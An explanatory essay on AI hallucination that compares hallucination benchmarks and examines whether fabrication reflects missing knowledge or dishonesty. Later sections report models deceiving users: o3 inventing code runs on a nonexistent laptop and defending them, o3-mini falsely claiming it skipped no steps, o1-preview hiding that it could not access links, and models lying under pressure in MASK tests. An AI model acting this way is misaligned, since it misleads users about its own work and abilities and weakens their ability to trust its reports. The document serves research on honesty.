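To judge how far to trust a model's answer, a user needs to know how often the model is wrong when it does answer. Neither the error rate nor the conditional rate measures this. The share of given answers that were wrong fell from 56% for GPT-5 to 39% for GPT-5.5, and from 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 26% for Claude Fable 5.1, even though the newer models guessed more readily. The questions are hard by design, so these rates are much higher than a user would see when asking about common subjects.

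The error rate on its own can also make a model that knows very little look reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, got only 16% of the questions right in the test by Jackson and colleagues, but its conditional rate was 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. A year later, Claude Fable 5.1 gave slightly more wrong answers but four times as many right ones. By September 2026 the lowest conditional rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters that presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

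### Whether the comparison is fair

The conditional rate can rise even if models have not become more willing to guess. It covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and a better model fails on fewer questions, which are harder on average.

The model in the earlier example got 40 questions right, got 30 wrong and declined 30. If its successor learned the answers to 20 of the declined questions and treated every other question as before, it would get 60 right, get 30 wrong and decline 10, and its conditional rate would rise from 50% to 75%. If it instead learned the answers to 20 of the questions the first model got wrong, the rate would fall to 25%. The model's willingness to guess on any given question is the same in all three cases.

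This effect could account for the whole increase between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5 gave about 12 abstentions or partial answers per 100 questions and GPT-5.5 about six, so a handful of newly learned facts would be enough. The change in Anthropic's models is harder to explain this way. Abstentions and partial answers fell from about 33 to 9 per 100, while right answers rose by 31. If Fable 5.1 had been as cautious as Claude 4.1 Opus on every question, most of the facts it gained would have had to be ones the older model declined to give. But one would expect a model to improve at least as much on questions where it already knew enough to guess. Fable 5.1 therefore probably guesses more, but the totals aren't enough to prove it.

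A better comparison would use only the questions that both models failed to answer correctly, and count how often each model guessed. Outsiders can do this because Jackson and colleagues published 600 of their questions, a tenth of the total. GPT-5.5 would have failed on roughly 260 of these, which is enough to detect a large difference in guessing but not one of five percentage points.

The choice of questions favours newer models. Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models from several companies and used the results to make sure the test was hard enough. They therefore selected questions partly for being difficult for the models of 2025. This put those models at a disadvantage that later models did not share, so some of the apparent progress since November 2025 may not be real. The bias affects comparisons between two models of 2026 much less.

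Newer models gain little advantage from having seen more recent text, because fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025. There is also little sign that developers trained their models on the published questions, which would raise scores without making the models more reliable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that when the company revised the benchmark in October 2026, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with public scores an average of 0.2 points lower.

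The settings also differ. "High" and "xhigh" are levels of reasoning effort, so GPT-5.5 also had more time than GPT-5 in this comparison. This probably matters little, since GPT-5.5's accuracy was 56% on "high" and 57% on "xhigh". The Claude Fable models ran with a "fallback", another model that can take over when the first refuses a request, so a few of the answers credited to Fable may have come from a different model.

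Instructions can have a larger effect than reasoning time. AA-Omniscience tells every model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, which most users never say. Blake cites a study by the marketing agency First Page Sage in which an instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. If that figure is roughly right, models would guess more in everyday use than they do on AA-Omniscience.

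Finally, the test forbids search, which most chat products now offer. The instructions allow a model to say that it needs more context or tools, which counts as an abstention. In a product, the same model could look up the answer when unsure. Jackson and colleagues argue that closed-book knowledge still matters, because a model that misjudges what it knows will skip searches it needs and make others it doesn't. Their results therefore offer some evidence about when an assistant will search, but not about how accurate it will be afterwards, which depends heavily on the sources it finds.

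### A second test, with longer answers

People also rarely ask chatbots for one-line answers. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests models in conversations instead. It starts from 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions to each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports the results.

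Without web search, GPT-5 hallucinated in 71.8% of cases and the later GPT-5.2 Thinking in 53.8%. This supports the finding that OpenAI's models gave fewer wrong answers over time, though part of the gap may come from the extra reasoning rather than the newer release. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases. Reasoning helped only up to a point, because models that reasoned for longer wrote longer answers with more claims. OpenAI had noticed the same thing about o3 and later reported it for GPT-5.5.

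HalluHard also separates invented sources from real sources that don't support the claim. When Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't search, 38.6% of its references on the research questions failed the check for whether the source exists. The same kind of error embarrassed Deloitte, and a leading model was still making it often without search at the end of 2025. HalluHard's rates are not comparable with those on AA-Omniscience, because its long answers have many more places to go wrong.

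### The highest scores so far

The best score on the AA-Omniscience index rose quickly from 4.8, which Claude 4.1 Opus held when Jackson and colleagues wrote their paper in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported a score of 13 for Google's new model, which it attributed mainly to higher accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 33 by March 2026 and still led in late April. Claude Fable 5 led Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in August with 43. GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

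A one-point lead means very little, because the same model's score can vary by at least that much. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 at launch and 16 a few months later, and Astra scored 44 on its "high" setting but 43 on "xhigh", where it reasons for longer. The rise from 4.8 to 44 is far larger than these differences.

Astra's score also shows that it guessed less than GPT-5.5. Claude models had the three highest accuracy figures in September, the lowest of which was 65%, so Astra's accuracy can't have been much above that. With an index of 44, it gave at most about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with GPT-5.5's 37. Its conditional rate was at most about 64%, well below GPT-5.5's 86%. This test, which OpenAI did not design, supports the evidence from OpenAI's flagged chats that Astra's answers contained fewer errors.

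xAI had made a similar change earlier in the year. Its Grok 4 had a conditional rate of 64% in November 2025. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 brought this down to 22%, then the lowest rate of any model tested, despite being clearly weaker than its main competitors overall. Jackson and colleagues had already found that larger models get more questions right but do not consistently have lower conditional rates. How much a model knows and how readily it guesses seem to be largely separate, and developers can improve one without the other.

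The newest results are the strongest evidence of this. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, creating version 1.1 of the benchmark. On a copy of the new leaderboard from the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis says most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose by three points, so these scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones or easily converted to the old scale.

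Gemini 4 Carbon's conditional rate was only 11%. Together with its index of 54, that implies that it got about 59 of every 100 questions right and fewer than five wrong, and declined or partly answered more than a third. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 of every 100 right on the same questions, but about 22 wrong.

Another new Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a conditional rate of 4%, so it gave at most four or five wrong answers per 100. But its index was no higher than 46, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. Whether users would prefer it to Claude Fable 5.1 depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The index gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight, and by that standard Fable 5.1 did at least as well as Argon. For a lawyer checking citations, a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one, so Argon would probably be the better choice.

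## Whether fabrication is a failure of knowledge or of honesty

A wrong answer is dishonest only if the model could detect that it might be wrong, and an error rate doesn't measure that. Gemini 4 Argon gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but this alone doesn't show that it is more honest.

### Mistakes, bluffs and lies

A model makes a mistake if it has learned a fact wrongly and nothing in its calculations marks the answer as doubtful. It bluffs if it has signs that it does not know but gives a definite answer anyway. It lies if it represents the truth internally but states something else. These words describe how a model's output relates to the information it holds, so applying them to software does not assume that it is conscious.

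In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure for detecting lies. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when not under pressure. For each of 1,500 examples, they neutrally ask the model three times about a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They also give it a prompt that creates a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement. A second model extracts the claim from each reply, and a definite claim that contradicts the belief counts as a lie.

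If a model's neutral answers disagree with each other, Ren and colleagues record it as having "no belief" and do not count its statement as a lie. Many fabrications probably belong in this group, since a model that invents a court case has no settled answer to contradict. Identifying a bluff therefore takes evidence other than a contradiction between the model's statement and its neutral answers.

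| | Neutral question, asked several times | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The same wrong answer | High confidence, and answers to related questions that fit the error |
| Bluff | Answers that vary | A low internal estimate of being right, but definite wording |
| Lie | The right answer | A false answer under pressure, or reasoning that contradicts the reply |

By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 was bluffing when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Bard's claim about the Webb telescope is harder to classify because Google published only one answer. If Bard gave the same answer every time it was asked, it had probably learned or read something misleading, but if its answers varied, it was guessing.

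None of these signs is conclusive. A model can make the same guess every time, for instance by naming the most popular sport whenever it doesn't recognise an athlete. Written reasoning is better evidence of a lie, but it may leave out part of what produced the answer. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that models occasionally state in their reasoning that they intend to lie, and then do so. More often, they say something false and self-serving with no evidence of intent.

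### Why the same error supports two readings

Hallucination can be seen as a limit of knowledge. A model can't recall a birthday that its pretraining text never mentioned, and people who misremember a date are not usually dishonest. These errors become rarer as models learn more or look things up. On this view, they reveal little about alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. AI Digest makes a similar distinction, writing of accidental falsehoods that "we can probably fix that over time".

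The opposing argument concerns training after pretraining. A model that lacks a fact can still say so, but developers have often rewarded right answers without rewarding admissions of ignorance. If training teaches a model to sound sure when it isn't, the model will mislead users about how far to trust its answers. That is a failure of alignment even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

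An invented citation can reflect a failure of both knowledge and honesty, since a model can lack the answer and give one anyway. The two explanations conflict over whether the model could have done better with the knowledge it had. If nothing inside a model distinguishes remembered facts from guesses, its fabrications can only be mistakes, and training it to be honest would accomplish very little. If the model does have a signal it can use to tell them apart, at least some of its confident guesses are bluffs.

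### Whether "bullshit" is a better word

In their 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit", University of Glasgow philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued for a third view, that the chatbot is indifferent to truth rather than lying or mistaken. They took the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar tries to make people believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true.

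"ChatGPT is bullshit" mainly argues that ChatGPT produces "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which aims at text that is convincing rather than accurate. The paper argues more tentatively that ChatGPT produces "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. ChatGPT might qualify because it imitates a person who has beliefs and something to tell the listener.

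On this account, ChatGPT's correct answers are bullshit too, because the same process produces them. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system has misperceived something, and therefore that connecting it to real sources will fix the problem. Their scepticism looks reasonable after Google's glue answer, although retrieval did reduce errors in the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested.

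*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that the argument misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a system that is not an agent. According to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, the argument misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology. The article's philosophical objection is that Frankfurt's project was moral. Indifference to the truth is a fault in a person who could have cared about it, and it is unclear what the corresponding fault would be in a program.

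The argument also seems to apply too broadly. A weather station that prints "12 degrees" has no intention to convey truths either, yet nobody would call its printout bullshit, because the number changes with the temperature. Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate a version of this objection, noting that rocks don't care about truth and aren't bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertions, but the weather station does too. The important question is whether the output changes with the facts, and researchers can measure that without settling whether a chatbot has intentions.

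Their description fits a bluff well. It fits less well when a model's internal estimate of what it knows changes what it says.

### How well a model can predict its own errors

Work on such estimates largely goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic researchers tested models with up to 52 billion parameters in two ways.

In the first test, a model answered a question, then labeled its own answer true or false. The probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence score. When the prompt included 20 worked examples, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Without examples, the scores were mostly close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped on short answers, presumably because differing attempts suggest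 guessing.

In the second test, the model had to predict, before answering, whether it could answer a question. Kadavath and colleagues collected 30 attempts at each of many trivia questions and calculated the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. They tested the trained predictor on new trivia questions and on other tasks.

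They evaluated the predictor by AUROC, the chance that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher score than one it usually gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

| Task | Predictor trained on trivia only | Predictor trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing the last word of a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
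| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Suppose that the scores for the two groups of questions follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model sets its threshold so that it still answers 90% of the questions it usually gets right. By a rough calculation, with the trivia AUROC of 0.864, it would also answer about 39% of the questions it usually gets wrong. With the stories AUROC of 0.606, it would answer about 82% of them. The signal could therefore prevent more than half of the errors on trivia with a modest loss of correct answers, but it would prevent few of the errors on stories.

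The predictor was also often badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, and it gave uniformly low scores on the story task. School mathematics is the only task in the table that neither predictor trained on, so its result of 0.752 is the best guide to how a broadly trained predictor might perform on a new task.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a predictor learns something specific to its own model or only which questions are hard for all models. They used two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predictor was better at predicting its own model's results than the other's, so there was some self-knowledge, but the effect was small.

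The experiment shows that training can extract the information, but not that a chat assistant uses it when deciding whether to answer. A person can have the evidence for a conclusion without drawing it, and the same may be true of a model accused of bluffing.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Anthropic researchers later found a signal of this kind at work in a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a simplified copy of the model out of "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features activated or suppressed which others. They then changed the strength of some features in the real model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

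Researchers tested a language model on which sport is played by "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognise. When the model continued a sentence about him outside the chat format, it produced an invented answer, pickleball. In the chat format, it replied with an apology that it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

In chats, a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially strengthened the "known" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, which in one case was chess.

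One of the researchers' examples was a hallucination they had not induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any interference, to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, whose name it didn't recognise.

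The Karpathy answer doesn't fit neatly into the table above. The model apparently recognised his name, and this switched off the caution that should have applied to the question about his papers. Its signal seems to have reflected familiarity with the name rather than knowledge of the papers. The error is closer to a mistake about its own knowledge than to a bluff, and a model trained to follow its signal faithfully would still have made it.

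Something similar may have happened in Mata v. Avianca. Schwartz asked ChatGPT about bankruptcy, airlines and an international treaty, which its training data would have covered well, but the model may have had no comparable signal for whether a particular decision existed. This is a guess, since nobody has examined that version's internal activity on those questions.

Lindsey and colleagues studied one model and chose examples where their method worked. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change the features much more strongly than the model does, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They take these results to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism. The study does not report how often the features predict an error, so it adds to the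 earlier AUROC scores but does not revise them.

Newer experiments suggest that signals can be much stronger when a model has learned the truth and then learned to conceal it. Some Chinese developers train their models to give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. In 2026 researchers wrote 90 questions on such subjects and tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When asked to judge whether its own answers were true, a model detected its falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4o's account of whether it had lied agreed with their verdict in 83.6% of cases when a follow-up question removed the pressure to lie.

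In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested ways to make models stop lying, and found that the most effective were prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples of honest behaviour. They described the ideal result as a "truth serum", a technique that makes a model truthful to the best of its own knowledge. This would remove all lies, but it would remove bluffs only as far as the model's signals are reliable, and it would not remove mistakes.

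### Code that o3 never ran

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce found a form of fabrication that is harder to excuse as ignorance. People and AI agents questioned a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 in more than 1,000 conversations. This version had no tool for running code, but Transluce found 71 transcripts in which it claimed that it could run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copy the numbers into its answer. The older models o1 and o3-mini also misrepresented what they could do.

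When users challenged o3's claims about actions it had never taken, it defended the claims with elaborate justifications. The 71 transcripts show that this was more than an isolated slip, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary use, because the agents were investigating the model rather than asking it typical questions.

An invented citation and an invented laptop each supply the kind of detail that a human expert could truthfully have given in the same place. People who post calculations online often did run the code on their own computers, and lawyers who cite a case are usually citing a real one. In both incidents the model also defended its invention, as when ChatGPT assured Schwartz that Varghese was real.

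Some people see o3's claims as improvisation. One user pointed out that o3 had claimed to need a whole weekend to read some documents that it had read in 36 seconds. The falsehood gained the model nothing, and the user would have been happier with the truth, so o3 seems more like an actor filling in a character's backstory than a liar pursuing a goal.

The two faults differ in what it would take to avoid them. To detect that the Varghese case was invented, ChatGPT needed information about thousands of court decisions. To detect that it had not run any code, o3 needed only to use the conversation itself, which contained no such step. More facts about the world or a web search would not have helped. O3's claim to have run code on a laptop, which did not exist, is also harder for a user to check than a citation, which can be looked up in a public database.

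The o3 case is therefore at least a bluff. Calling it a lie would require evidence that the model had an internal representation of the truth when it answered. In a later turn, it may no longer have had access to the reasoning behind its first answer. It would then have had to reconstruct what it had done, and it might have given a plausible but false account without concealing anything.

Researchers have found better evidence of lying in other reasoning models. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to factor large numbers without skipping steps. For 6,340,427, which is 1861 × 3407, the summary of the model's reasoning appeared to show that it relied on quick checks, noticed it had skipped steps, and decided to tell the user it hadn't. They chose this example because it was unusually blatant, but the same prompt often led the model to claim falsely that it had skipped nothing.

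Citations can involve the same fault. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview, an early version of o1, for a brownie recipe with online references. Its reasoning included a statement that it couldn't access web addresses, but it went ahead without telling the user.

An invented reference can thus be a bluff in one conversation and close to a lie in another. Researchers can't tell which it is from the reference alone. They need the model's reasoning, repeated answers or some view of its internal features, and most users have none of these.

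### From fewer errors to more honesty

A model can make fewer false statements simply by learning more, so a drop in false answers does not show that it has become more honest. Those who claim that assistants have become more honest often cite such a drop in newer models, on the mistaken assumption that false answers are dishonest.

The measures used earlier make this precise:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

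More knowledge reduces the first factor on the right, and a greater tendency to abstain reduces the second. GPT-5.5 had a lower error rate than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience entirely because the first factor fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro almost entirely because the second fell, so only Google's improvement is direct evidence that a model became more likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

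Even the second factor is an imperfect measure of honesty, since it counts both sincere mistakes and bluffs. A better measure would include only questions on which the model has some indication that it doesn't know the answer. For instance, researchers could ask each question ten times, select those that get inconsistent answers, and count how often the model answers them in a confident tone when it is free to abstain.

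Suppose a model's answers to 40 of 100 questions vary when the questions are repeated, and it still gives definite answers to 32 of those 40. Its successor has learned more facts, so its answers vary on only 20 questions, and it gives definite answers to 16 of those. The successor gives a definite answer despite this variation half as often overall, but the rate among questions where its answers vary is still 80%, so it is no more likely to admit ignorance on those questions.

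Ren and colleagues found that real models can differ in knowledge without differing much in honesty, though they tested for lies rather than bluffs. GPT-4.5 gave 40% fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than GPT-4o. Under pressure to lie, the two models lied at nearly the same rate, in 43.5% and 44.5% of examples respectively.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to score lower on honesty (−0.60). The second figure needs caution because a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, and larger models are more likely to have consistent beliefs, so they have more opportunities to lie. The test also measures lying under pressure, often on behalf of someone else, which is very different from inventing a birthday in answer to a simple question. All of the models date from early 2025 or before. Still,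 the results are good evidence that more knowledgeable models aren't automatically more honest.

Someone who asks an assistant about the dose of a medicine might reasonably say that the distinction doesn't matter, because a wrong dose does the same harm whether it comes from a mistake, a bluff or a lie. If newer models give fewer wrong answers, users are better off, and the reasons matter mainly to researchers. Some newer models do decline to answer more often, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to misrepresent its own abilities.

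This reply is right about the harm from a given answer, but the cause of a fabrication affects what a user should expect from the next answer. A model that improved by learning more facts is safer on the subjects it learned about but may be as misleading as ever on others, whereas one that improved by detecting gaps in its knowledge should also be safer on untested questions, at least where that detection works. The difference matters even more when an assistant reports on its own work, because more general knowledge would not lead it to disclose that it skipped a step.

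The evidence of increased abstention is a stronger part of the reply. If a program says "I don't know" when its own signals indicate that it doesn't, it is honest in the only sense researchers can test, even if it learned to do so for a reward. GPT-5-thinking-mini partly meets this standard, because it seems to have been fairly good at choosing which questions to decline.

However, abstaining more often is not enough. A model that says "I don't know" about something it would have answered correctly and consistently is also misreporting what it knows. Experiments with *KARL* showed that some training methods that reward abstention have this effect, and a benchmark that counts only wrong answers would record the change as an improvement.
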